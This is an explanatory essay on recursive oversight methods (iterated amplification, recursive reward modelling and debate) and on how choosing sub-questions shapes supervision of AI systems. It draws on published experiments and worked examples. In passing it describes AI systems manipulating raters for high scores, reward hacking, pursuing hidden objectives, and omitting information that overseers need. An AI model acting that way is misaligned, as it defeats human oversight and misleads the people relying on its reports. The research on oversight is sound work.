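# Choosing how to decompose a question in recursive oversight: arbitrary choices and learned rules

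## What recursive oversight is and where decomposition enters

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that is too hard for a person to judge directly. Typically, the person breaks the judgement into smaller questions, AI systems answer them, and the person uses the answers to judge the whole. The methods are called recursive because a smaller question may still be too hard and need to be broken up in turn. They belong to scalable oversight, a wider field that studies how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at the task. The methods differ in who chooses the smaller questions, and it is often unclear how to tell whether the choice was good.

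### The missing training signal

A machine learning system improves by receiving a signal of how well it did. For some tasks a program can supply the signal, for example by applying the rules of Go to determine who won. For others a person supplies it, for example by labelling an image. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes another class of tasks, "beyond human scale", where a single person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge an attempt. Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

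Christiano and colleagues' most detailed example is a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. Suppose a city wants to train an AI system to judge which design is better. It could train the system to imitate human judgements, but those may be very far from the best available. It could train on the long-term record of transit systems, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. Or it could train on something quick to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained hard on such a measure may end up manipulating people into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

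*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the difficulty formally. Let *x* describe the current state of the world and *y* an action, and let a function *f*: *X* → *Y* give the action that people would truly prefer. This function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. The two problems are how to train a model to compute *f* and how to check that the trained model computes *f* rather than something similar. The paper argues that earlier theory addressed checking but neglected learning. In the transit case, *x* would hold both designs and everything relevant about the city, and *y* would be the name of one design.

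Asking more people does not necessarily help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A larger panel of reviewers would average out random mistakes but not systematic ones, and a model trained on the panel's approval will tend to make exactly the errors that the panel misses. The task that worries Bowkis and colleagues is judging, from a large body of experiments, how likely it is that a new AI system is pursuing a hidden objective. This is difficult in the same way as the transit question, but the stakes are higher.

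Too much output can also remove the signal. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume of such output to threaten human review long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

### Overseers, assistants and trees

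The *overseer* is the person, or the model standing in for one, whose judgement supplies the training signal. The *assistant* is the AI system being trained, which answers sub-questions. A *decomposition* is a set of sub-questions chosen to help answer a larger question, together with a way of combining their answers. For example, if the assistant replies that one transit design costs less and the other serves more people, someone still has to weigh those two facts to answer the larger question.

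*Factored Cognition*, Ought's project on splitting reasoning into small and mostly independent tasks, includes a thought experiment about delegation. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question from a branch of physics they have never heard of. They will probably fail. Suppose they can hand tasks to 100 copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes but works so fast that the answer comes back at once. If every copy also has 100 copies of its own, there are 10,000 workers two levels down, most of whom don't know the original question. Ought asks which tasks such an arrangement could and couldn't do.

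The questions form a *tree*, with the original question at the top, each question's sub-questions below it, and questions simple enough to answer outright at the bottom. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) gives a tree for 384 × 19, which splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. The first splits into 300 × 10 and 300 × 9, the second into 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, and so on down to single digits and multiplication by ten.

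The number of questions in a tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so working through the whole tree every time soon becomes impractical. The usual remedy is *distillation*, which trains a model to give directly the answers that the slower, decomposed process produced. If it works, the model eventually computes 384 × 19 in one step. Evans and colleagues caution that it may not work, since no general method compresses an exponentially large tree into a single step.

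Splitting off the hundreds is only one way to begin. Multiplying 384 by 20 and subtracting 384 gives the same 7,296 with less effort. "Split off the leading digit" and "round to the nearest ten, then correct" are both *rules for decomposing*, which are procedures, written or learned, that take a question and return a decomposition. A calculator can confirm that both rules give the right product, and counting the steps shows which is quicker. The calculator is an *outside measure*, a check of the final answer that does not depend on the decomposition. Unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code returns the right outputs, play a similar role in programming. The city with two transit designs has no outside measure, or none that it can consult within ten years.

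### Who picks the sub-questions

In *iterated amplification*, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, the overseer chooses the sub-questions. The overseer asks a copy of the assistant a sub-question, reads the reply, asks another, and eventually answers the original question. The assistant then learns to imitate the answers that the overseer and the copies produce together, and the improved assistant takes part in the next round. The scheme requires that a person coordinating several copies can do better than one copy alone, though a small advantage is enough. Christiano and colleagues mention in passing that a very sophisticated assistant might one day take over finding useful sub-questions too.

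*Recursive reward modelling* leaves the choice with the overseer but lets models help with it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a reward model, which learns from a person's feedback to score behaviour. These scores serve as the reward for training an agent. The first agent, *A*₁, learns a task that the person can judge unaided. *A*₁ then helps the person judge the work of *A*₂, and in general *A*ₖ₋₁ helps the person judge *A*ₖ. For example, to train a model to write a fantasy novel, the person would ordinarily have to read every attempt in full. With helpers, the person can look at a plot summary, a grammar check, an account of how the characters develop and an assessment of the prose.

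This depends on a result being easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, but argue that it holds again if the person also asks for an explanation. The transit comparison is one of these exceptions because it has only two possible answers. Nobody can grade the bare reply "the second design" without redoing the comparison, but if the reply includes reasons, the overseer can break them into parts to check.

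Leike and colleagues also require each piece of the evaluation to be simpler than the whole. Together, the pieces must be exhaustive, because the new agent may arbitrarily change any aspect that nobody assesses. If the evaluation of transit designs leaves out noise, a model trained on it could produce a design that is cheap and fast but very loud. As a safeguard, they propose that one agent suggest a decomposition and another criticise it by naming what it omits. Alternatively, feedback on the decomposition could come from later results in the real world, which for a transit system would again mean waiting ten years. The critic seems useful for finding omissions, but if it looks only for those, it would not notice when a complete list divides the question badly. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of one agent grow in the training of the next. If the mistakes stay bounded,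 and each round of reward modelling yields an agent that acts as its user intends, one could argue step by step that the whole chain is sound, as in a proof by induction.

In *debate*, the AI systems choose the decomposition. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in short statements while a judge, acting as the overseer, picks the winner. The debaters decide which point to contest next, so a debate follows a single path down the tree of possible arguments. For example, one debater says that the first transit design is cheaper, and the other replies that the estimate omits two years of closed streets. They then argue only about the streets, and the ridership forecasts never come up. Some researchers would not call debate recursive oversight, and keep the term for schemes that build up from weak oversight to stronger.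 Debate still matters a good deal for the choice of decomposition, because it might work even where a person could never have thought of the question that exposes the error.

None of the three has been tried much on real work. The review of related work in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the techniques not yet tested on realistic tasks. It also summarises earlier experiments by other researchers, in which debate helped judges when the debaters knew something the judge did not, but otherwise helped little. More experiments have since studied debate as a source of training signal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weak judge assigns better rewards after hearing a debate, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking, in which a model collects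 reward without doing what the task intended. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is still too early to rank debate and recursive reward modelling for agents in commercial use, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Two ways to divide the transit question

Christiano and colleagues set out a tree for the transit comparison. Its first two levels run roughly as follows:

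- Which design is more useful?
  - What particular needs does each serve well or badly?
  - How many people could each carry, and how many are likely to use it?
  - How does each perform in general, in speed, waiting time and reliability?
- Which design costs less in total?
  - What are the costs other than money, such as disruption and lost space?
  - What will construction cost?
  - What will maintenance cost over the years?
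  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- What risks or problems might each design have?

The question about risks is not divided further, but elsewhere there is a third level of concrete tasks. For construction, the assistant looks for comparable projects, estimates what they cost, and then works out how this one differs.

It is a reasonable tree, and most planners would probably recognise it. A different overseer might begin with the residents:

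- How does each design affect commuters from the outer districts?
- How does it affect people who have no car?
- How does it affect the households and shops along the construction route?
- How does it affect taxpayers who will never ride it?

Under each heading, the assistant would ask what that group gains, what it pays and what could go wrong for it. Much of the same material appears in both trees, but at different levels. In the first tree, groups of users appear only at the third level, below particular needs, which are below usefulness. Suppose the second design shortens most journeys by a few minutes but cuts one poor district off from the hospital. In the tree that starts with residents, the overseer would read about that loss early. In the first tree, an assistant two levels down may have folded it into an overall judgement that the second design is "somewhat more useful". The tree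 that starts with residents has weaknesses too. For example, interest on the city's debt belongs to no particular group, so the assistants might count it four times or not at all.

The overseer also has to combine different things in the two trees, weighing usefulness against money and risk at the top of the first, and one group of people against another at the top of the second. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this takes value judgements, such as how to compare benefits or which risks to accept, and they hope that the assistant will learn those judgements along with everything else. Answers to sub-questions can also share errors. For example, a single forecast of population growth could feed the estimates of ridership, crowding and maintenance. If the forecast is wrong, all three estimates will be wrong, and an overseer who takes their agreement as independent confirmation will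 be too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing scheme deals satisfactorily with linked errors like these. They add that some sub-questions will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, and that decomposition is still useful so long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

Christiano and colleagues apply a lenient test to a decomposition. The answers to its sub-questions must help at least a little, but the decomposition need not be efficient. Both transit trees would very likely pass, so the test doesn't help choose between them. Christiano and colleagues observe that with an outside measure, no person would need to propose a decomposition, because an AI system could search for whatever method predicted best. Without such a measure, the decomposition can define the task. An overseer who picks a tree for the city is then partly deciding what "the better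 design" means, perhaps without noticing.

The overseer's habit is not a safe guide either. Evans and colleagues thought it unlikely that people's usual way of solving mathematics problems would yield the most useful decompositions. They saw finding out which kinds help most, and training experts to produce them, as part of the research. In mathematics, one can at least compare the final answers with the correct ones. Without such a check for the transit system, or for most of the work that recursive oversight is meant to reach, it is unclear what makes one decomposition better than another and who can tell.

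## How iterated amplification produces and learns a decomposition

Iterated amplification copies the overseer's decompositions without trying to distinguish good ones from bad. In the notation of Christiano and colleagues, *H* is the overseer, *X* is the assistant, and another model, *H*′, learns to predict which sub-questions *H* will ask. Their implementation runs four processes in parallel, and one of their test problems is simple enough to show all four.

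Let σ be a fixed reshuffling of 64 numbered objects, where σ(*x*) is the place object *x* moves to. Then σ¹³(*x*) is where *x* ends up after 13 reshufflings. *H* can look up a single move, such as σ(17), and always gets the correct answer. *H* never sees the whole reshuffling at once, but can ask *X* about anything that takes more than one move.

### The four processes

1. *H* answers a question with help from *X*, and the system records each step. To find σ¹³(5), *H* asks *X* for σ⁶(5). Suppose *X* replies 40. *H* then asks for σ⁶(40), and *X* replies 17. That accounts for 12 moves, so *H* looks up σ(17), finds 22, and answers 22.
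2. *H*′ trains on these records. Given σ¹³(5), it should produce the sub-question σ⁶(5). Given the reply 40, it should produce σ⁶(40), and so on to the final answer.
3. *H*′ takes the place of *H*. The system draws new questions, *H*′ breaks each one up, *X* answers the pieces, and *H*′ combines the replies. The system keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. *X* trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning. In the example it would see σ¹³(5) and 22, but neither 40 nor 17.

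In general, a record has the form τ = (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*), where *Q* is the original question, each *Q*ᵢ is a sub-question with its reply *A*ᵢ, and *A* is the final answer. The designers fix *k*, the number of sub-questions, in advance. Each record covers only one level of the tree. The lower levels contribute only through *X*'s replies, which *X* learned from earlier rounds.

At the start, *X* answers at random and is no use to *H*. But *H* can compute σ² and σ³ from look-ups alone, and *X* learns to copy those answers. Once *X* can compute squares and cubes, *H* can use it to compute every power up to 7. As *X* learns each new range, *H* can reach powers up to 15, then 31, then 63. Christiano and colleagues found that at each stage *X* alone was always a little less accurate than *H*′ and *X* together, as one would expect when a model imitates a target that keeps changing.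 *H*′ and *X* together were also slightly less accurate on each new range of powers than *X* was on the range below, because each answer in the new range depends on several correct answers from the lower one.

*H*′ has to keep training throughout because *H*'s behavior depends on the replies, which change as *X* improves. In these experiments, for instance, *H* returned a question mark whenever the replies were inconsistent or did not determine an answer.

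### A rule learned by imitation

*H*′ is already a learned rule for decomposing questions. It takes a question, returns sub-questions and combines the replies. It learns this procedure by imitating *H*, and nobody wrote it by hand.

In the reshuffling task this is easy. The system writes exponents in binary, where 13 is 1101, 6 is 110 and 3 is 11, so halving an exponent and rounding down means deleting its last digit. *H*′ has to learn to delete the digit, copy *X*'s reply into the next question, and add a look-up if the deleted digit was a 1. If *H* had subtracted one from the exponent each time, *H*′ would have learned to do that instead. Training doesn't reward *H*′ for a shorter tree or a more accurate final answer, or penalize it for repeating a poor question that *H* once asked.

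Christiano and colleagues compare their method with expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In expert iteration, a slow search through possible moves finds better moves than the neural network would choose alone, and the network trains to imitate the search. Iterated amplification has a very similar loop, but in a board game the result of the game provides a check on the search. Iterated amplification relies only on how *H* divides questions and recombines answers. If *H* combines answers wrongly, *H*′ will learn the mistake and *X* will train on the results of *H*′ as if they were correct.

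The method therefore depends a good deal on *H*. Evans and colleagues describe a version in which one model learns to do the jobs of both *H*′ and *X*. They call it a strong assumption that people can break every task into slightly easier ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, makes a similar assumption and illustrates it with computer security. A person asked to defend a collection of servers and routers could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The interaction is the easiest of these to forget, and an *H*′ that learned from someone who usually forgot it would usually leave it out too.

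### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, training a new model for each. A short program served as *H*. The table lists each task, how the program divides it, and how many times the experimenters had to call the program during training.

| Task | Question | How *H* divides it | Calls to *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does *x* end up after *n* reshufflings? | Halve *n* | 7,000 |
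| Sequential assignments | What is the value of *x*, in a list of 64 definitions such as *x* := *f*(*y*, *z*)? | Look up the definition of *x*, then ask for *y* and *z* | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of *f* add up to, over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group of points that contains *x*? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
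| Shortest path | How many steps is it from *x* to *y* along one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The baseline model, trained directly on correct answers, needed tens of millions of labelled examples to learn these tasks. Iterated amplification came close to its performance with, at worst, a modest slowdown, and without being given the correct answer to any whole question. OpenAI stresses that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

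Iterated amplification saves *H*'s labour. *X* still trained on a very large number of answered questions, but *H*′ and *X* produced those answers, which roughly doubled the computation per question. *H* only had to teach *H*′ how to decompose, and a few thousand demonstrations are plenty for a rule like "delete the last digit". Union find and shortest path have the most complicated procedures of the five tasks, and they took the most calls to *H*.

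It is hard to say how far this saving would carry over to real work. Christiano and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold, because breaking up a task with *X*'s help can't be harder than doing the task without it. That seems right about the difficulty for *H*, but a person's choices may still be hard to predict, since two planners may divide the same transit question differently, as may one planner on different days. Christiano and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations, and perhaps a high-quality language model to play *H*′. Such models are now common, so that obstacle is smaller than it was in 2018.

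They also say that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. OpenAI explained at the time that the team had postponed using an actual person because that would have introduced complications. It also described the tasks as ones with known direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know". In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method, and of no published work that had tried to apply it to tasks in natural language.

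### Two correct ways to compute a power

The program that stood in for *H* halved the exponent, following two rules:

- σ²ⁿ(*x*) = σⁿ(σⁿ(*x*))
- σ²ⁿ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σⁿ(σⁿ(*x*)))

From an exponent of 13, this rule leads to 6, then 3, then 1, which *H* can look up, so the decomposition has three levels. *H* could instead have reduced the exponent by one at a time, using σⁿ(*x*) = σ(σⁿ⁻¹(*x*)). That rule leads from 13 to 12, then 11, and so on down to 1, which makes twelve levels. Both rules give the same correct answer for every *x*.

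Someone who worked through either tree by hand would need 13 look-ups, because the object has to move 13 times however the questions are grouped. Halving saves work only because *X* learns to answer σ⁶ in a single step. *X* can't learn a power reliably until it has learned the powers below it in the tree, so it can learn σ¹³ after three training stages with halving and after twelve with single steps. For an exponent of 63, the numbers of stages are five and 62.

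Errors also build up more slowly with halving than with single steps. Suppose, for illustration, that *X* reproduces what it was taught 99% of the time and that its errors are independent. With halving, *X*'s answer to σ¹³(5) depends on seven learned answers: one for the 13th power, two for the 6th and four for the 3rd. All seven are right about 93% of the time. With single steps, the answer depends on twelve learned answers, which are all right about 89% of the time. For an exponent of 63, accuracy falls to about 73% with halving and 54% with single steps. Real errors would not be independent, and *X* became far more accurate than this in the experiments, but halving would still accumulate less error.

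The choice of rule also determines what else *X* has to practise. To answer questions about the 13th power by halving, *X* needs to be good at the 6th and 3rd powers, but not the 12th. With single steps, it needs every power in between. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions must cover all the sub-questions *H* will ask, as well as the questions people care about, and they leave this to the system's designer. This was simple for powers, but it is much harder for a question about transit if the designer doesn't know in advance how people will divide it.

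### How a random choice becomes a learned one

When *H* halves an exponent, the question determines the sub-questions, but in the shortest-path task *H* doesn't know which sub-question will be useful. The task is to find the number of steps from *x* to *y* in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. *H* first checks whether *x* links directly to *y*. If it does, the answer is 1. If not, *H* asks *X* for the first point after *x* on the path to *y*. When *X* replies with a point *z*, *H* checks that *x* links to *z*, asks *X* for the distance from *z* to *y*, and adds 1.

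Choosing *z* means choosing a decomposition. The sub-question "how far is it from *z* to *y*?" is useful if *z* lies on the shortest path. Otherwise, the total will be too large even if *X* answers the sub-question correctly.

*X* therefore has to learn to name a good first point, and *H* trains it with a procedure that looks circular. Asked for the first point on the path from *x* to *y*, *H* puts the very same question to *X* and receives a candidate, *z*. *H* then obtains another candidate, *w*, by tossing a coin between asking *X* again and picking a random neighbour of *x*. If *x* links to only one of the two candidates, *H* returns that one. If it links to neither, *H* returns a random neighbour. If it links to both, *H* asks *X* how far each is from the target and returns the closer one. (The procedure as printed has *H* measure the distance "from *z*", which is itself one of the candidates.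 The comparison makes sense only if *H* measures the distance to *y*.)

Suppose that *x* links to only two points, *a* and *b*, and that *y* is two steps from *a* but five from *b*. Early in training, *X* outputs random points, most of which are not neighbours of *x*, so *H* usually returns *a* or *b* by chance. *X* learns to output either one with equal probability, so the decomposition is arbitrary at this stage.

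Once *X* can estimate short distances, *H* returns *a* whenever *a* is among the candidates. *H* misses it only if both candidates are *b*. Let *p* be the share of the time that *X* names *a*. The other candidate is *a* with probability *p*/2 + 1/4, because half the time it comes from *X* and half the time from an even draw between *a* and *b*. *H* therefore returns *a* with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)(3/4 − *p*/2).

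If *p* starts at 50%, *H* returns *a* 75% of the time. If *X* then learns to name *a* 75% of the time, *H* returns *a* 91% of the time, and 97% after another round. *X* eventually names *a* almost every time, even though *H* never knew that *a* was right and no one told *X* that it was.

The textbook method, which Evans and colleagues give for comparison, finds the same answer by exhaustive search. To find the distance from *s* to *t*, it computes the distance from *s* to each point that links directly to *t*, takes the smallest, and adds 1 for the last step.

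In the experiment, *H* looks at only two candidates at a time and relies on training to accumulate the results. This suits an overseer who can ask only a few questions and cannot see the whole network.

Without the comparison, *X* would not improve and would keep imitating a random mixture of neighbours forever. The comparison works because some facts about the network are certain. *H* can test directly whether a link exists, so *X* can reliably learn distances of one step, then two, and good choices spread outwards from the target. An overseer with two ways of dividing the transit question would also have to compare them, but has no obvious equivalent of checking which is fewer steps from the answer.

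### Handing over the choice and losing the tree

In the shortest-path task, *X*'s reply already determines which distance *H* asks about next, while *H*'s program determines the rest of the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated *X* might take over the rest. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a comparison of several safety proposals, also allows for training systems to find good sub-questions and combine the answers.

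Both proposals leave open what the system would learn from. A model that imitates *H*'s sub-questions does roughly what *H*′ does now. To do better than *H*, the model would need a way to compare sub-questions, as in the shortest-path task, but the overseer might then be unable to check the model's choices.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) studies models that examine a long input, decide for themselves how to split the task, and pass the parts to further model calls. These models often recover from a bad first decomposition, but the first attempt still has an important effect on overall performance.

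In iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues ran it, *X* trains only on questions and final answers, so it need not follow *H*'s decomposition, and they expect that it generally won't. It may learn to treat the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together.

More recent work suggests what a model may learn instead. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of up to 100 reshufflings of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after each reshuffling. They trained on correct answers and nobody showed them a decomposition, so this was not an amplification experiment. The models consistently learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring reshufflings into groups and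 then combined the groups, much as *H* does when it halves an exponent. Others first worked out whether the whole sequence amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used a grouping method to find the right one among those left.

Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned. Both methods gave correct answers on sequences of the length used in training, but models that relied on grouping alone generally stayed accurate on longer ones. Li and colleagues had to look inside the models to tell the methods apart. They altered internal activations and trained small classifiers to read them. They caution that their measurements are consistent with the models using these methods but don't prove it. An overseer who had taught *H*′ to halve exponents could not conclude from *X*'s correct answers that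 *X* halves them too.

*H*′ is still available after training, however. Evans and colleagues propose using its learned decomposition then too, so that a system can answer easy questions in one step and break up harder ones for greater accuracy. A person could then read the sub-questions that *H*′ generates, although each of *X*'s answers would still come from whatever method *X* had learned.

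## When a choice of decomposition is arbitrary and when it changes the answer

A choice of decomposition can be arbitrary in three senses, one of which is harmless. In this sense the choice is *indifferent*, meaning that several decompositions work equally well. For example, someone adding a long column of figures with a reliable calculator gets the same total whether they split it into halves or thirds.

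A choice is *blind* when one decomposition is better but the overseer cannot tell which. People can be no better than chance at picking the better one, and they get a worse answer when they pick wrong. A choice is *defining* when there is no outside measure of the answer, so the decomposition partly settles what counts as a good answer. The choice between the two transit trees is partly defining.

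Real choices are rarely arbitrary in only one sense. *MedSNIP* (2026), a study of medical fact-checking, tested 72 combinations of six models that split answers into short units, the same six models as checkers, and two versions of the procedure. The checker's ability mattered more than which model did the splitting, so the choice of splitter was closer to arbitrary than one might expect. Still, when GPT-5.4 split an answer into single facts and then grouped them into larger snippets, the whole process cost 19.1% more than checking the facts one by one.

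In the same experiment, one of the six models, Gemma-4-31B-IT, tied for first in how closely its divisions matched the reference boundaries, yet it had one of the smallest gains in checking. Someone who chose a splitter by how sensible its divisions looked could easily have picked it.

### Early in the tree and early in training

The claim that early choices matter most is ambiguous, because "early" can mean near the top of the tree or near the start of training.

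Everything further down the tree depends on how the overseer first divides the original question. If that division leaves out side effects, for instance, no assistant below will be asked about them. A poor division near the bottom usually damages only one branch, but that can still spoil the final answer if every branch has to be right.

Early in training, the assistant is too weak for any decomposition to help much, so the choice hardly affects the answers. But the choice does affect which questions the assistant later practises.

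The assistant learns the questions at the bottom of a deep tree first, as it did with the powers, so the division at the top becomes useful only late in training. An overseer who chooses that division before training starts is therefore guessing what the assistant will be good at much later.

### An invented example

Suppose an overseer can ask the assistant a question directly or use one of two decompositions. Assume that the final answer is right only if every sub-answer is right, that errors are independent, and that the overseer combines the replies without mistakes. The numbers in this example are invented.

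| Method | Accuracy now | Accuracy after training on the two broad sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 75% | 75% |
| Four narrow sub-questions, each 95% accurate | 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% | 81% |
| Two broad sub-questions, each 85% accurate now and 97% later | 0.85² ≈ 72% | 0.97² ≈ 94% |

Before training, the four narrow questions work best, and the two broad ones do worse than not decomposing at all. After training, the two broad questions are best by about 13 percentage points. The decompositions themselves haven't changed, so which one is best depends on what the assistant can currently do.

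Answering *k* sub-questions with accuracy *p* each beats answering directly with accuracy *d* only if *pᵏ* > *d*. To beat 75%, four sub-questions need an accuracy of just over 93% each, and two need just under 87%. The two broad questions fall short of this threshold by less than two points. They do better than the four narrow ones when their accuracy exceeds 90.25%, because 0.9025² equals 0.95⁴.

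An overseer would need fairly precise measurements to detect this. Even with 100 marked answers to a broad question, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true accuracy could be 90%. Marking the answers also requires someone who knows the right ones.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If the answers to both broad questions were wrong in exactly the same cases, both would be correct 85% of the time, compared with 81% for all four narrow questions, even before any further training. An overseer who knew the accuracy of every sub-question could therefore still pick the wrong decomposition if they didn't know how often the errors occur together.

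The invented example also counts only the model's own errors, which makes decomposition look better than it often is. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) attributes losses on long texts to the model, the task and the step that combines the results. The model's errors can grow faster than the length of the text, which is a reason for splitting the text into short chunks. But separating chunks that depend on one another loses information, and merging the partial results can introduce new mistakes.

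### The same reversal in fact-checking

Many fact-checking systems split a claim into sub-claims, ask a model to verify each one, and accept the claim only if all of them pass. This resembles the invented example, except that some mistakes do no harm, because one failed sub-claim is enough to reject a false claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of a sub-claim by its "atomicity", the base-2 logarithm of the number of single facts it contains. Sub-claims with one, two and four facts have atomicities of 0, 1 and 2.

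Different verifiers were most confident at different sizes. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter model that received retrieved passages as evidence, did best with two facts at a time. FActScore, an earlier system, uses eight worked examples to teach a model to produce sub-claims with one fact each. That seems like the careful thing to do, but it was too fine for this verifier. (Confidence here means the gap between the probabilities that the verifier gives to "true" and "false". It is not the same thing as accuracy, but Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the two.)

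*OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that grades generated output by writing sub-questions about it. On 200 test samples, its average scoring error was 0.083 with at most 10 sub-questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. The longer lists tended to repeat a requirement, which gave it extra weight, or to add requirements that nobody had asked for. Some of the added error came from the model breaking the required output format more often when it wrote more sub-questions.

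Whether decomposition helps can depend as much on the evidence the assistant has as on how well the assistant works. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares checking whole claims with checking sub-claims. On PHEMEPlus, a collection of claims, decomposition raised the F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, by about 0.06 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. When all the sub-claims shared the evidence for the whole claim, the gain almost vanished. On another collection, MMM-Fact, decomposition without matched evidence lowered the score by about 0.07. An overseer who had seen only the first result would reasonably, but wrongly, have decomposed the MMM-Fact claims too.

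### Understanding a question well enough to divide it

In these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers and could compare several decompositions. An overseer facing a new question usually can't make that comparison. Some critics of factored cognition think the difficulty is deeper, because choosing well among decompositions requires an understanding of the problem that the person at the top of the tree does not yet have.

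Someone investigating why a town's bees are dying might first ask about pesticides and learn that hives far from any farm are doing just as badly. That might lead them to ask what the failing hives have in common, and they find that all of them came from the same supplier. The second question is the useful one, but they had no reason to ask it before answering the first. On this view, people who solve hard problems alternate between asking and answering, and they finish decomposing a problem only when they have solved it.

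Iterated amplification allows some of this, because each sub-question can depend on the replies to earlier ones. But the overseer has only a limited number of questions and a limited time to think about them. To see why that could matter, suppose that *y* measures how well the overseer understands the problem, and that each answered sub-question adds a fixed fraction *c* of the current *y*. After *t* sub-questions, understanding has grown to

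*yₜ* = (1 + *c*)ᵗ *y*₀.

The increase depends on *y* because people who understand more ask better questions. If each sub-answer instead covered a fixed fraction of the whole problem, every problem would take the same number of questions, which is hard to believe when one problem is a textbook exercise and another is an unsolved conjecture.

With *c* = 0.5, ten sub-questions multiply the overseer's understanding by about 58, which would not be enough for a problem that required a hundredfold increase, even if every reply were perfect. A person working alone for years might gain only a thousandth as much from each small step, but 20,000 such steps would multiply their understanding by about 22,000. Real progress is far less regular, and the value of *c* is unknown, so the model is little help in judging which problems are out of reach. It does explain why good answers might not make up for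 having too few chances to ask.

The overseer could ask the assistant for the best way to divide the question. The critics reply that a good answer depends on progress with the original question, so finding the best sub-questions may be about as hard as solving the problem. The assistant may also fail to report information that the overseer needs to choose well. An assistant that spends a thousand hours on the pesticide question may come across the supplier's name, judge it irrelevant to pesticides, and leave it out of its reply, so the overseer would never learn that there was a better question to ask.

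Defenders of iterated amplification reply that a very large tree of questions might not need to reason as a person does, because it could try many decompositions and keep the ones that work. If each question has two sub-questions, the tree contains about 10³⁰ questions after a hundred levels. A hundred rounds of training would be enough to imitate it if each round added one level perfectly.

This reply seems fair for questions where success is easy to recognise. In the shortest-path task, for example, *H* could compare two candidate points because it could check individual links with certainty. If nobody can tell which decomposition worked, a larger tree only produces more candidates.

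### Whether it is enough to help at all

Christiano and colleagues apply a lenient test to decompositions, under which the collaboration "just needs to help *at all*". If ten copies together do 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. They compare the copies to a human organisation, which often outperforms its members despite office politics and conflicting interests. The copies have neither problem, and they can work one after another if a task is hard to do in parallel. In the bee example, asking about pesticides would be good enough if ruling them out made the final answer slightly more accurate.

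Training can turn small gains into large ones. Suppose the assistant starts with an error rate of 25% and fully learns each improvement. A decomposition that removes half of the remaining errors in each round brings the rate down to about 3% in three rounds. One that removes only a tenth of them takes 20 rounds to reach the same rate. An overseer who can run the extra rounds doesn't need to know which decomposition is more efficient.

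In the invented example, the four narrow questions pass this test because 81% is better than 75%, and the two broad questions fail it. The overseer would therefore use the narrow ones. Training would then preserve a blind choice, because the assistant would keep practising the narrow questions and might never practise the broad ones, which would stay at 85% and look like a bad choice whenever anyone checked. This need not do lasting harm, since the assistant can improve on the narrow questions as well. If it reached 98.5% accuracy on each, the four together would also give 94%.

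A decomposition has to beat a higher standard in every round, because the assistant gets better at answering the original question directly. Once the assistant can do so with 81% accuracy, four sub-answers that are each 95% accurate no longer add anything.

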